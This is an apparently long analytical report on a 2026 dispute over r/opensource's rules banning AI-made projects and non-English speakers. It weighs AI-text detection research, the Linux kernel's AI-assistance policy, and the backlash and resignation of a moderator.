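Press coverage conflated three rules that a forum could adopt separately: requiring posts in English, forbidding AI translation, and turning away people who don't speak English. Velasco wrote of a ban on posts in other languages. Parzl's (2026) German headline, *r/opensource verbietet KI-Projekte und nicht-englische Nutzer*, refers to a ban on "non-English users", and a Reddit user whom Parker quotes objected to "the no translated English point".

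The table applies each of these rules to some invented Korean developers.

| Developer | Posts must be in English | No AI translation | Authors must speak English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks no English and posts in Korean | Barred | Allowed | Barred |
| Speaks no English and has an LLM translate | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Speaks no English and has a friend translate | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
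| Speaks good English but drafts in Korean and has an LLM translate | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| Writes halting English without help | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |

Wolvereness's wording fits the last column, but the reason about telling texts apart fits the middle one. People who read "speak English" literally would therefore disagree with people who go by the rule's purpose about several of these developers.

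Developers with halting English are probably the largest group. Many programmers read English documentation every day but would struggle to write three good paragraphs about their own work. Wolvereness didn't say how much English is enough. These developers can usually check a translation, so the concern about verification hardly applies to them. But if they ask an LLM to correct their grammar, they are posting LLM output, and the moderators may think an LLM wrote the whole announcement.

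### Who objected, and on what grounds

The user Parker quotes, a native English speaker, accepted that Reddit is mainly American but pointed out that people all over the world use it and that Google Translate is free. The user asked why the forum was "gate-keeping someone based on their English level".

The point about a worldwide membership applies especially to open source, because a lot of important software began among people who worked in other languages. Ruby, a popular programming language, came out of Japan in 1995, and most of the discussion about it was in Japanese for the first few years. A rule like r/opensource's would have made it harder for Ruby's early users to tell programmers elsewhere about the language.

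A post translated with Google Translate is also AI-translated. The service has used neural networks, the technology underlying LLMs, since 2016, and Google has more recently added its own LLM, Gemini. The post may read differently from a chatbot's prose, because a plain translation tends to follow the original sentence by sentence, but using a free translator won't do much to help moderators who can't tell AI writing from AI translation.

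Popular AI objects that the rule can exclude developers because of the tool they use to communicate, however good their software is. It gives the example of someone who writes clear documentation in another language and uses translation only to join a discussion in English. El Khyat reports a similar complaint from critics, that the rule risks shutting developers out just because of a language barrier.

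*Le subreddit r/opensource consacré aux projets open source bannit l'IA*, an article on the French programming site *Developpez.com*, reports that the rule drew accusations of exclusion and xenophobia. The charge of exclusion is correct, because Wolvereness told a group of people to go elsewhere. Xenophobia is harder to support because it is a charge about motive, and Wolvereness's stated reasons concern translated text. The rule doesn't exclude a Korean or a Brazilian who speaks English. Still, nearly everyone it turns away is a foreigner to an American, and Wolvereness offered them no other way to take part. The brusque wording also made hostility easy to suspect, and fellow moderator Dan Brown objected to both the rule and its wording.

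Some non-native speakers had been complaining more broadly about attitudes to AI-assisted writing. In a post that wasn't about r/opensource, Hong Minhee, a Korean software developer, wrote that native speakers who dismiss all such writing don't notice their own privilege. Hong compared them to people who have never done housework and scoff that washing machines make others lazy.

The burden also depends on a person's first language. Hong cites a score of 89.2 out of 100 for the linguistic distance between Korean and English, which share no roots and use different scripts. German and French speakers already recognize many English words. Hong calls LLMs an "equalizer" because it can take disproportionately long to put a simple idea into natural English without one. If that's right, the same English requirement is much harder for a programmer in Seoul to meet than for one in Berlin.

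Not every non-native speaker agrees. On Lemmy, a network of forums similar to Reddit, JayGray91, who learned English as a second language, argued that people like them got by before LLMs became popular and would be fine now. Another commenter there, mrmaplebar, thought learners would improve faster by doing their own writing, "mistakes and all", since readers can ask about anything unclear.

This advice is reasonable for someone with limited English, but it doesn't help someone who knows none. It also relies on patient readers. A learner who makes mistakes on r/opensource has to hope that the moderators will still accept the post as English, and one who gives up and uses an LLM risks a permanent ban.

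### The case for the rule

There is a better case for the English requirement than its wording suggests, because a forum is more useful when its members can read all of it. If an announcement is in Korean, most members of r/opensource can't tell whether the program would be useful to them, and the moderators can't tell whether the replies are helpful or abusive.

Readers also respond to an announcement with questions, such as whether the program runs on their system or why it contacts a server. An author who needs a translation tool for every exchange will sometimes misunderstand them. The mistake may be only a nuisance, but it could be serious if the question is about a security flaw.

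These are good reasons to have a shared language, and they give some support to preferring authors who can use it, but they don't depend on AI.

The argument that does depend on AI is that an exemption for translation would make the ban hard to enforce. If the moderators accepted AI-translated posts, anyone caught posting an LLM's text could claim to have only translated it, and the moderators would have no quick way to show otherwise. Wolvereness was already worried about the number of people asking for exceptions, so a rule that invited more arguments probably had little appeal.

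The worry about unverified translations is weaker. People usually read a second language better than they write it, so many authors can check a translation they couldn't have produced. Authors who know no English can have a different tool translate the result back and compare it with the original. This would usually catch a missing "not", though it wouldn't catch an odd tone. Native speakers also post wrong descriptions, and the Go moderator's complaint about inflated descriptions had nothing to do with translation.

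### Whether anyone can tell the difference

Wolvereness's claim about AI-written and AI-translated posts raises the questions of whether moderators can recognise English that came from an LLM and whether they can then tell if a person wrote the original. Research is much more encouraging about the first question.

The best-known result on detection software no longer describes the best programs. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven programs on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the programs wrongly labelled about 61 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-made, but they got nearly all of the American ones right. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one program.

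This happened because many of the programs measured how easily an LLM could predict each next word and treated predictable text as a sign of AI. Learners with a small vocabulary tend to choose common, predictable words. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share that the programs flagged fell to about 12 percent.

Later programs do much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested several on nearly 2,000 passages written by people and on AI-made counterparts. The best, a commercial product called Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse, even in passages of 50 words or fewer. An open-source program in the same test wrongly flagged a large share of the human writing, which is a problem for a forum that might prefer open-source tools.

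Some people are also good at recognizing text written by an LLM. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer paid annotators to read 300 non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an LLM had written each one. Annotators who seldom used LLMs did little better than guessing, but the majority verdict of five who often used them for writing was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

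A moderator who reads announcements every day might well become as good as those five, though probably not as good as their combined vote. The task on r/opensource was also harder in some ways, because Reddit posts are often shorter than articles and the LLMs of October 2026 were newer than the ones in these studies. Still, moderators who wanted to know whether an LLM had produced a post's English could often have found out, particularly with a good detection program.

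Knowing that an LLM produced the English in an announcement doesn't settle where the ideas came from. Suppose r/opensource received 100 announcements in a week, of which LLMs had written 20 from nothing and translated 5 from people's own drafts. A more accurate detector wouldn't help the people who used translation, because even one that never made a mistake about the source of the English would flag all 25. One in five of the people it flagged would have written their own announcement.

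Two studies tested similar cases. In *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, Weber-Wulff and colleagues (2023) tested 14 detectors on a set of documents that included nine written by people in other languages and then machine-translated. The detectors were less accurate on these than on documents people had written in English, though with only nine translated documents the comparison is rough. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had LLMs polish human writing to different degrees. Detectors often flagged text that an LLM had barely altered, and they were poor at telling light polishing from heavy rewriting. Translation replaces every word of the original, so it leaves even less of the author's own writing for a detector to analyze.

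Wolvereness was therefore probably right that moderators can't reliably tell AI-written posts from AI-translated ones by reading the English, but they can find other evidence in the project itself. A developer who has written code comments and answered bug reports in Korean for eight years very likely drafted the announcement in Korean too. Moderators would often see this evidence anyway, because they already have to check a project's age and contributors on its GitHub page. It would be missing if the author had written all the comments in English, as many programmers do whatever their first language.

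Moderators who can't tell translated posts from posts an LLM wrote from nothing can accept both instead of rejecting both. The choice depends on which mistake does more harm. Accepting both would let in some LLM-written announcements, but the projects would still have to be a year old and have several contributors and a community. Rejecting both keeps out every developer who depends on translation. Since the other rules already stop most weekend projects, the English rule prevents little extra slop among announcements. It matters more in the comments, where the project minimums don't apply and anyone can paste in an LLM's opinion.

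### Narrower rules

The community around the programming language Hare is at least as hostile to AI as r/opensource's moderators. Hare's *LLM usage policy* bans LLMs for code, documentation, bug reports and mailing list posts, and warns that people who rely on them elsewhere shouldn't expect a warm welcome. But the community recognises that some people use LLMs to translate or to correct their English. It pledges to read contributions generously "without requiring high English language skills", and invites anyone who is uncomfortable in English to write in their own language and let others translate.

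Hare's approach addresses the enforcement argument better than a ban on non-English speakers does. Someone caught using an LLM in Hare's community can't claim they had no other way to take part. Honest authors have less reason to use one, so LLM text on the mailing list is more likely to be the kind the community wants to keep out.

If developers post in their own languages, readers have to do the translating. On a small mailing list, a few people might have to translate an occasional message. r/opensource is far larger, and its front page would be hard to browse if many posts were in Korean, Portuguese or Arabic. Moderators would have to machine-translate those posts and their replies before they could apply any other rule. That takes little time for each post, since web browsers can translate a page in a click or two and Reddit has offered its own machine translation since 2024. But a moderator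 could miss an insult or a scam that the tool had garbled, and one who avoided AI would need bilingual volunteers.

The other half of Hare's approach, a promise to tolerate imperfect English, would be easier to copy. It would add almost no work for moderators, who would only occasionally have to ask what an author meant. It would also remove the doubt about the developer with halting English listed in the table, which would reduce much of the temptation to have an LLM polish a post.

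AerynOS, a Linux distribution, bans LLM-made code, documentation, issues and artwork but allows translation with LLMs. Original-Syn, a user on another Linux distribution's forum, quotes the AerynOS policy as making an exception for "purely translating texts for issues and comments to English". The developers say they may add exceptions for other uses related to accessibility.

An issue is a report of a fault or a request for a change, and its value depends mostly on whether it's accurate. If a Korean user reports that AerynOS freezes when a laptop wakes from sleep, a developer can test whether it does. Who chose the English words matters much less. An announcement on r/opensource is harder to check, because readers have to install the program to find out whether the description is fair, and few will.

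Copying the AerynOS exception would take moderators very little time if they believed people who said they had translated a post, but they could then no longer remove a post just because it read like an LLM's work. Investigating each claim would bring back the arguments that Wolvereness wanted to avoid.

Authors could also post the original beside the translation. Popular AI suggests that moderators ask for the original when a translation is unclear, and r/opensource could require it with every translation. Announcements would be twice as long, but readers could skip the half they didn't need. A moderator with doubts could run the original through a translation tool and check, perhaps in a minute or two, whether the two versions roughly agreed. Members who knew both languages could point out mistakes, which would address most of Wolvereness's worry about unverified translations.

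An original doesn't prove that a person wrote the announcement. Someone could have an LLM write it in English and then produce a Korean "original" in a few seconds, and the moderators would be even worse at recognising LLM text in Korean than in English. But the trick would look strange from an account with years of comments in fluent English and none in Korean, and most people who post an LLM's text without much thought probably wouldn't bother.

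This last rule looks like the best trade-off for r/opensource. Moderators would spend a couple of minutes on the posts they doubted and no extra time on the rest, and the front page would stay in English. Someone determined to cheat could get an LLM-written announcement past it, but would still need a project that met all the other conditions.

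## The Linux kernel and the meaning of "uses AI"

Parker quotes the top comment under Wolvereness's post: "I guess Linux is no longer allowed here?" The commenter asked because Linus Torvalds now uses AI to develop the kernel. Zorz reports that more than a dozen commenters asked about Linux, and the Lunduke Journal raised it on X. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. It controls the hardware and divides memory and processor time among programs. Torvalds wrote the first version in 1991 and still decides what goes into the kernel.

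If the new rule excludes Linux, the rule is flawed, since hardly anyone would want an open-source forum to do that. This objection assumes that Linux contains AI-assisted code, which is well established, and that "uses AI" covers any project containing such code, which is more doubtful.

### AI-assisted code in the kernel

The commenters probably had in mind eight patches (proposed changes) that Torvalds published on 10 October. They concern many threads (strands of work that a computer runs side by side) reading the same file. The kernel keeps a copy of the file in memory, and each thread adds one to a shared counter before reading and subtracts one afterwards, so that the kernel knows the memory is in use. Rudra (2026) explains in *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI* that the threads interfere with each other because they all have to update the same counter.

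Torvalds's patches let the threads skip the counter. To keep that safe, the kernel waits briefly before it reuses memory that has left the cache, which leaves some memory idle. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Experiments with AI-Generated Kernel Code, Sees 3x Speedup* (2026), eight threads on Torvalds's laptop went from about 10 million reads a second to between 30 and 33 million, with some security protections switched off. A single thread went from about 8 million to nearly 9 million.

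Torvalds said Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, wrote the code and the test programs, reviewed the known problems and wrote the first draft of the accompanying message, all "under my direction". He took the measurements himself.

But these patches are a poor example for the objection, because they weren't part of Linux. Torvalds put them in a separate branch (a parallel copy of the code for experiments) whose name included "with-llm". He listed their unresolved problems and named no release that would include them. He had not merged them by 12 October, when Linuxiac wrote about them.

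A better example is from August, when Torvalds used AI to track down a bug in a driver for Intel graphics chips. It's FOSS's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug* reports that he restarted the computer 18 times to find a one-line fix, which was due to appear in Linux 7.3. The AI would have given up earlier, and Torvalds suspected that the people who trained it "may not be quite as stubborn as I am".

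Other developers had started before him. In 2025, kernel developer Sasha Levin revealed in a talk that an LLM had generated one of his patches. This surprised even the maintainer who had accepted it, according to LWN, a news site that covers kernel development. By May 2026, the kernel was receiving AI-assisted fixes every week. One week's batch included changes to graphics drivers, Bluetooth and network file-sharing code, according to a summary on daily.dev.

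In July 2026, kernel developers were arguing about Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed changes. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds To Critics of AI Coding On Linux* cites a figure from Sashiko's creators that in tests it found 53.6 percent of the bugs that people would later fix. Torvalds wrote that Linux "is not one of those anti-AI projects", and that anyone who had issues with that could fork it "or just walk away". In the same message, which Willison (2026) reproduces, he called AI a tool like the others kernel developers use, and conceded that its usefulness might not have been clear a year earlier.

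Torvalds was more guarded at a conference in Prague that October. He said he really liked using AI, but people needed to be "very careful" with it when doing "something real and important". According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds On Why AI Works For Him* (2026), he also complained that AI tools were burying maintainers in questionable bug reports and "mindless band-aid kind of patches".

### The kernel's written policy

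The kernel's rules on AI came out of a meeting of its maintainers in late 2025. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that they agreed that a person must take responsibility for every patch, that contributors should disclose their tools, and that purely machine-generated patches are unwelcome. Levin offered to write this down but didn't promise that anyone would enforce it. The document first appeared with Linux 7.0.

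Every kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* (September 2026 copy) forbids AI agents from adding this line because only a human can legally certify this. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

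The Linux kernel documentation also asks contributors to add a line disclosing AI use. The version for Linux 7.1 asked them to name the tool and the model. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed shortening this to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models provided "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and almost no useful information to maintainers. The September copy of the documentation uses the shorter label.

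*KI-Verbot bei r/opensource* (Langner, 2026), a German commentary published two days after the ban, reports that the kernel was dropping its labelling of AI code. That would make AI-assisted patches harder to find, but the signature on a patch could still identify a person who answers for it.

Some kernel developers wanted stricter rules. PC Gamer reports that Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel engineer at Oracle, complained of growing "LLM slop" and called it silly to think of LLMs as "just another tool". Torvalds replied that there was "zero point" in discussing slop in the documentation, because the people who send it won't label it. He's surely right that they won't, but a written policy still gives maintainers a rule to cite when they reject a patch.

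The documentation's most demanding rules are for people who use AI to find bugs. The AI assistant must try to write a small program that triggers the bug, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real. Otherwise, it must write a fix, test it, and state anything it couldn't test. It must never send a report itself, so a person has to look at the result first. The documentation says these rules exist because maintainers "waste too much time" on unverified reports and untested fixes.

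Wolvereness had a similar complaint about time. The kernel project dealt with the problem by making senders do more of the work before a maintainer sees a submission, while still letting them use AI.

### What the announced wording covers

Pearl quotes the start of Wolvereness's sentence as "if your project uses AI". "Project" can mean a program or the people who work on it, and the Linux objection works only if it means the people. The kernel itself doesn't use AI, since it contains no LLM and a computer can run Linux without contacting one. If "uses AI" describes what a program does when it runs, the rule never excluded Linux, because the only other words that could exclude it are "made by AI", and few people would describe 35 years of work by thousands of programmers that way.

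Wolvereness doesn't seem to have meant the rule so narrowly. Otherwise the moderator could have told the user who asked about bug checks that it didn't cover them. The title of the post, "Your tokens aren't valuable", is also about how people make software, not what it does.

The table sets out how the announced wording treats different uses of AI.

| Use of AI | Example | Under the announced wording |
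|---|---|---|
| An LLM writes most of the code | ArtCraft, the free design suite | Barred as "made by AI" |
| An LLM writes some of the code | Linux | Barred if "uses AI" covers developers' tools; otherwise it depends how much code counts as "made by AI" |
| An LLM looks for bugs and people write the fixes | A hand-coded program whose author has an LLM check each change | Barred only if "uses AI" covers developers' tools |
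| The program has an AI feature | A video player that generates captions | Barred because it "uses AI" |
| People write software for AI systems | A hand-coded MCP server | Barred as "intended for AI" |

The wording is clearest about the caption generator and the MCP server, even if people wrote every line of both. Programs that people wrote with some help from an LLM must be far more common by now, but the wording is least clear about them. A moderator who wanted to keep carelessly generated code off the forum would presumably want the rule to be clearest about those programs.

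Even if the ban covers only "obvious" use of AI, as Pearl reports, it could still apply to Linux, because anyone can search the kernel's commit history for "Assisted-by".

A broad reading of "uses AI" also has no clear limit. Some kernel maintainers expect patches to go through Sashiko before they will accept them, according to InternetUA's *Творець Linux Лінус Торвальдс пояснив свій підхід до використання ШІ* (2026). AI may therefore have reviewed even a patch written by hand. In *Slop Free Software*, a discussion on the FreeBSD operating system's forum, one user argues that avoiding AI completely is already impossible because of projects such as Git and LLVM, a set of components for building compilers. The user gives no details, but if AI-assisted code in a developer's tools counted against a project, hardly any new software could pass.

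### The list of banned projects on X

A post on X, which Pearl reproduces, claimed that people could "no longer discuss" projects including Linux, Chromium, Firefox, VS Code, Python, VLC, Blender and Git on r/opensource. This overstates the ban, since Wolvereness wrote about "your project", which wouldn't cover a member who posts news of a Python release.

The post also took the broad reading, assuming that "any AI contributions" would disqualify a project. Firefox and VS Code, both on the list, would fail even the narrow reading that lets Linux through. Firefox has AI features, including a chatbot sidebar, and VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has a built-in AI assistant.

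The case against Python and Git is weaker than the case against Linux, which has patches labelled as AI-assisted. Python's guide for contributors has treated generative AI as a tool that can help if used with judgement. Git's instructions have been stricter, allowing AI as an aid but warning that reviewers will reject patches that look AI-generated or that the sender can't explain. Both projects probably contain some AI-assisted code, but a policy that permits AI doesn't prove that anyone used it.

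### Exceptions and discretion

The moderators were less strict in the comments than in the announcement. Linux would reportedly remain welcome, and software that generates captions might be allowed. Popular AI noted that the discrepancy between the announcement and these exceptions was unresolved as of 27 October.

An exception for Linux is sensible, but the reason for it matters to other projects. One possible reason is that AI wrote only a tiny part of the kernel's tens of millions of lines. That was true in October 2026 but may not stay true for new code. By November, Torvalds was crediting AI fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. In one part of the kernel, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports.

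Another possible reason for allowing Linux is that a person reviews and signs every patch. This reason is better, but it would cover many other projects too. Suppose three people have maintained a backup program for four years, and an LLM wrote 5% of last year's changes, all of which they reviewed and labelled. They work much as the kernel's developers do, so if Linux is allowed because people answer for its code, their program should be allowed too.

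The last possibility is that Linux is too important to leave out. Moderators may well think so, and a forum is entitled to discuss what its members care about. But if importance is the test, the backup program's developers could copy all of the kernel's practices and still not know whether they could post.

Discretion has advantages over a fixed limit. If r/opensource allowed no more than a tenth of a project's code to come from an LLM, moderators would have no way to measure the share, and anyone whose post they removed could claim to be under the limit. With discretion, a moderator can remove a program that appeared yesterday with thousands of lines of code and a boastful announcement, without having to prove a percentage. A moderator can also allow a caption generator because deaf viewers need it.

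Discretion works best for projects the moderators already know. Nobody needs to investigate Linux, but a moderator who is short of time gives an unfamiliar program only a quick look, and the rule permits removing it. Newcomers are the most likely to be judged by the rule's literal wording and the least likely to have seen a moderator's reply deep in a comment thread. Asking is risky for them because seeking an exception after a failed post can bring a permanent ban.

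The moderators' discretion seems worth keeping, but there is little reason to keep the exceptions out of the rules. The moderators could publish a few decided cases. The rules might state that Linux is allowed because people review and sign every patch, that automatic captions are allowed, and that a program generated from a prompt and never reviewed is not. Writing this would take perhaps half an hour. The backup program's developers could then compare their project with these cases, and there would be no percentage to argue over. Some people would describe their projects to resemble the permitted examples, but they can already make a project look acceptable by not mentioning AI.

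### Judging the work instead of the tool

Critics of the ban would drop the rule about AI altogether. Smith (2026), in *Reddit's r/opensource AI Ban Targets the Wrong Problem*, contrasts the ban with Linux's approach and asks how software teams can enforce quality and accountability without banning the tools developers use. Langner asks in a headline who actually checks the code.

The argument is that a bug does users the same harm whether a person or an LLM wrote it. Users are better off when someone understands the program and will fix it. Torvalds's October patches came with measurements and a frank list of faults, which many hand-written programs lack. A rule about tools would count against his patches but not against a careless program written by hand.

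Someone would have to check the quality of each project, and reading a program of a few thousand lines properly takes hours. r/opensource's moderators are volunteers who already felt overwhelmed by messages. The kernel has specialists for each part of its code, and even they are struggling. Torvalds said in Prague that the load on maintainers had become a real problem, and InternetUA reports that he thinks the main limit is now how much people can review without wearing themselves out. Geerling made the same point about reviewers of smaller projects. It would therefore be unreasonable to expect two or three Reddit moderators to judge the quality of every project announced there.

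That reply is convincing against a test of quality but much less so against a test of accountability, because the kernel's policy mostly requires specific actions from contributors. A maintainer can quickly see whether a patch is signed. r/opensource could similarly require authors to state what an LLM did, confirm that a person has reviewed all the code, and answer readers' questions about it. Moderators would only need to step in when an author made no such statement or plainly couldn't explain the program.

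People would lie under this rule, as Torvalds expects the senders of slop to do. Lying takes no more effort than staying silent, so the rule would catch few of the people who now hide their use of AI. But it would stop penalising those who are open about it, and the minimums for age and contributors would still apply.

Someone who thinks AI has no place in open source, however carefully people use it, would still object to a well-reviewed AI-assisted patch. Wolvereness's statement that AI is "incongruent" to the community suggests that view. But a moderator who holds it will find it hard to explain why Linux may stay, when Linus Torvalds, who runs the project, has told people who object to AI that they can walk away.

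## The backlash, the split among moderators and the promised changes

By Monday, 26 October, two days after Wolvereness announced the rules, r/opensource had lost a moderator, people who disliked the rules had a rival forum to go to, and a follow-up post had promised changes. Reporters disagreed about how many of the forum's own members were angry and which rule had angered them most.

### 24 to 26 October

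The moderator Wolvereness posted the rules on a Saturday. According to Pearl, somebody created r/TrueOpenSource, an open-source subreddit that tolerates AI, the same day. Wolvereness then edited the announcement to give the new subreddit's creator a "shout out" and to express hope that it would be "a great refuge for those affected by this policy".

That was a sensible reaction for someone who wanted AI out of one forum. A second forum has no downside for r/opensource's moderators, and it gives them somewhere to send people who might otherwise ask for exceptions.

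The argument reached X through the Lunduke Journal, a publication by the technology commentator Bryan Lunduke. Parker thinks it "probably didn't help" that Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, commented on the journal's post. A comment from someone that well known brings a post to many people who have never heard of the forum it is about.

The technology site The Verge then picked up the story, and Pearl and Parker both published articles on Sunday, 25 October. Their articles linked to the thread, so the press was also sending people there. By Monday there was coverage in German and Polish. *Open source w tarapatach. Społeczność podzielona po ostatnich zmianach* (Banasiak, 2026) called the community divided and attributed the criticism to the restrictions on AI and on new developers.

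Popular AI names a second rival, r/OpenSourceAIAllowed, that appeared during the backlash. Both forums were new, so a developer who announced a program on either one that week would have reached very few people, and having two rivals divided that small audience. There are no published figures for their membership or activity, so it isn't clear whether either became a useful substitute for r/opensource.

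### Who was objecting

Wolvereness blamed the hostile response on "some guy on twitter claiming to be alternative news", whose editorial had pointed hundreds of people to the thread. Parker presumes the editorial was the Lunduke Journal's post, because that post mentioned the Linux kernel and the timing fitted. Parker also found that almost all the top comments came from users who had never posted in r/opensource before, and concluded that the moderator might be right.

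That finding is what one would expect if the commenters came from X, but they may instead have been longtime readers of r/opensource who had never posted there. Most people who read a forum never post in it. A reporter can't easily tell the two groups apart, because Reddit doesn't publish lists of a subreddit's subscribers and since 2025 has let users hide their past posts from their profiles. New rules about who may post might also prompt silent readers to comment for the first time.

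Pearl, whose article appeared two hours before Parker's, thought the community was broadly receptive to the new rule, though with many exceptions. Pearl supports this with a link to r/TrueOpenSource, where people alienated by the rule were going, so it's poor evidence that r/opensource's members welcomed it. Pearl could still be right, since members who agreed with Wolvereness had less reason to comment than those who didn't.

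Other reporters described broader anger. PC Format reported a wave of criticism that continued after a moderator called for nuance. According to *Le subreddit r/opensource consacré aux projets open source bannit l'IA*, many users thought the decision went against the spirit of collaborative development. Neither account distinguishes the subreddit's members from visitors.

Votes don't show what members think either, because visitors can vote too and Reddit shows only the total. Suppose 300 visitors from X all upvoted a comment attacking the ban, while 150 members upvoted it and 250 downvoted it. The comment would score 200 and might sit near the top of the page, although most of the members who voted disagreed with it. Without the visitors, it would score minus 100 and few people would see it.

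Wolvereness estimated that hundreds of people had come from X, so a distortion of that size is plausible. But 200 members who all disliked the ban would have produced the same score on their own.

The moderators had better information than the reporters, because Reddit shows them how many people join and leave their forum each day. They could also have polled members and counted only accounts that had taken part before 24 October. Anyone could have compared the comments written before and after the Lunduke Journal's post. If the earlier comments were just as hostile, X could not have been the main cause. None of the reporters describes such a comparison, and even a careful comparison would miss the silent members, who make up most of any large forum.

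Whether the critics were members matters, because r/opensource exists mainly for the people who use it. If most users were content, the moderators would have had good reason to wait out a few days of abuse from strangers. But much of the criticism is valid regardless of who made it. Someone who came from X and asked whether Linux was still allowed had found a gap in the rule.

People who disliked AI also objected, so visitors who came to defend AI can't explain all of the backlash. Pearl found that both pro-AI and anti-AI commenters pointed out that core open-source projects now use AI to write code. Parker reports that the English rule upset most of the people who supported the restrictions on AI.

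Reporters also disagreed about which rule caused more of the backlash. Parker thought the AI ban had upset most users in the thread, while Velasco called the English rule the most controversial. Both could be right, because the AI ban had many defenders as well as many opponents, but hardly anyone seems to have defended telling people who don't speak English to go elsewhere.

### Dan Brown's objection and resignation

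At least one critic, Dan Brown, was a moderator of r/opensource. Brown, who posts on Reddit as ssddanbrown, is a web developer in Britain who makes BookStack, an open-source program for writing and sharing documentation. BookStack is about ten years old and has had many contributors, so the new minimums didn't threaten it. Brown also runs a website called Is it really FOSS?, which checks whether software described as free and open source really is, so he cared what got onto the forum.

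According to Zorz, Brown learned of the changes from moderator notifications. He said of the language rule, "I don't agree with that rule. Especially so with how it was said."

By Sunday afternoon, angry Reddit users were looking up Brown's profile on Mastodon, a social network. He directed them to his comment on the thread and wrote a blog post that evening, "The /r/opensource Rule Changes". According to Langner's summary, Wolvereness had made the rules without the rest of the team's agreement. Brown thought the AI rule was unenforceable and the language rule was hurtful.

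Popular AI's account of the same post is slightly more cautious, saying that Brown could not see any prior consultation. Wolvereness could still have discussed the rules privately with another moderator. Even so, a team that discussed new rules without telling one of its members would not have consulted properly.

Brown acknowledged that Wolvereness did a large share of the moderation work, and this may help explain what happened. Someone who does most of a job gets used to deciding things alone, and might see little point in waiting for colleagues who do less.

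Consulting them would still have been worth a day's delay. A colleague who read a draft would quite likely have raised Linux and translation, since commenters raised both within about a day. Brown would presumably have at least asked for kinder wording. The moderators could then have dealt with these problems privately, before hundreds of people were arguing about them.

Wolvereness had already conceded that enforcing the AI rule would depend on moderators' discretion. Discretion is harder to rely on when moderators disagree about the rule, because a moderator who thinks it can't be enforced will probably remove fewer posts than the one who wrote it.

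On Monday morning Brown removed himself as a moderator, writing, "Life is too short to be stressing about subreddit moderation drama". Popular AI reports that he cited the escalating dispute and the stress. Strangers had sought him out over the weekend about rules he hadn't written. He clearly opposed the rules, but it would go too far to say he resigned purely in protest.

His departure probably increased Wolvereness's workload, which was one of the main arguments for the rules. Some of that work has little to do with AI. Two days before the announcement, Brown recalled his frustration, as a moderator of r/opensource, with the head of Chainguard, a software security company. Brown accused him of repeatedly trying to market the company on the forum through "scare-mongering news articles". None of the new rules would obviously stop an established company from doing this, so the remaining moderators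 have to judge such posts one by one.

### How members judge their forum's rules

Comments in one thread are a poor guide to what members think, but *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) studied the question across 5,225 English-language subreddits, which together had about two thirds of all activity on Reddit. It used archived copies of the subreddits' home pages to work out which rules each one had between April 2018 and December 2023, and found 67,545 different rules.

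An LLM then sorted the rules by wording and subject. To measure members' opinions, the researchers used an existing collection of posts and comments in which people discussed how their own forum was run. They compared subreddits with and without a given kind of rule, weighting the comparison to allow for other differences between them, such as size and subject.

The table gives the share of subreddits with some of these kinds of rule, alongside the r/opensource rules that seem to fit them.

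| Kind of rule | Share of subreddits | r/opensource, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, off-topic and low-quality posts | 75% | The AI ban |
| Advertising and self-promotion | 43% | Minimums for projects that people advertise |
| Who may take part | 21% | The year-old account and the English rule |
| Raids and mass voting by groups | 9% | None reported |
| Any mention of banning | 4% | Permanent ban for seeking an exception |

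Members thought better of how their forum was run when it had rules about who may take part, commercial activity, or how to format and tag posts. They also thought better of forums whose rules emphasised what people may do more than what they may not. Opinions improved as soon as moderators added a rule, but the improvement usually faded after about six months.

These results are averages over thousands of rules, most of them probably as mundane as requiring a tag in the title, so some rules can be received very badly despite a general improvement. The results seem to favour Wolvereness, who added rules about participation and promotion, yet the response to the announcement looks like the opposite of what they would predict. However, few new rules threaten permanent bans or attract press attention.

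The result for participation rules is also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers checked the LLM's sorting against their own, it scored only 0.61 out of 1 on that category, compared with 0.93 for rules about commercial activity, so some of the rules it counted as participation rules may have been about something else.

A more serious difficulty is that satisfaction among remaining members is a bad test of a rule meant to keep people out. People who leave a forum, or can't post in it, stop contributing opinions about it. If 60 of 100 r/opensource members approved of the moderators, and 30 of the 40 critics moved to r/TrueOpenSource, approval would rise to 86 percent (60 of 70) without anyone changing their mind. A study of r/opensource in the spring of 2027 might find its members happier with the moderators for this reason. It would also find no complaints from programmers who speak no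 English and had obeyed the English requirement.

The finding about wording is easier for moderators to use. r/opensource could have invited posts in imperfect English instead of telling people to leave. Friendlier wording would be easy to try, although it might not raise members' opinions as much as the study suggests, because moderators who write friendly rules may also be friendlier in other ways.

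### The promised adjustments

The follow-up post of 26 October had the title "Adjustments will be made". Popular AI describes it as a promise to revisit the rules.

Popular AI reported that, as of 27 October, the moderators had still not reconciled the announcement with the exceptions they had suggested for Linux and automatic captions. No later version of the rules is known, though the moderators may have rewritten them in November without press coverage. None of the reported promises dealt specifically with the contributor minimum, so the nine-year-old package with one contributor was apparently still ineligible.

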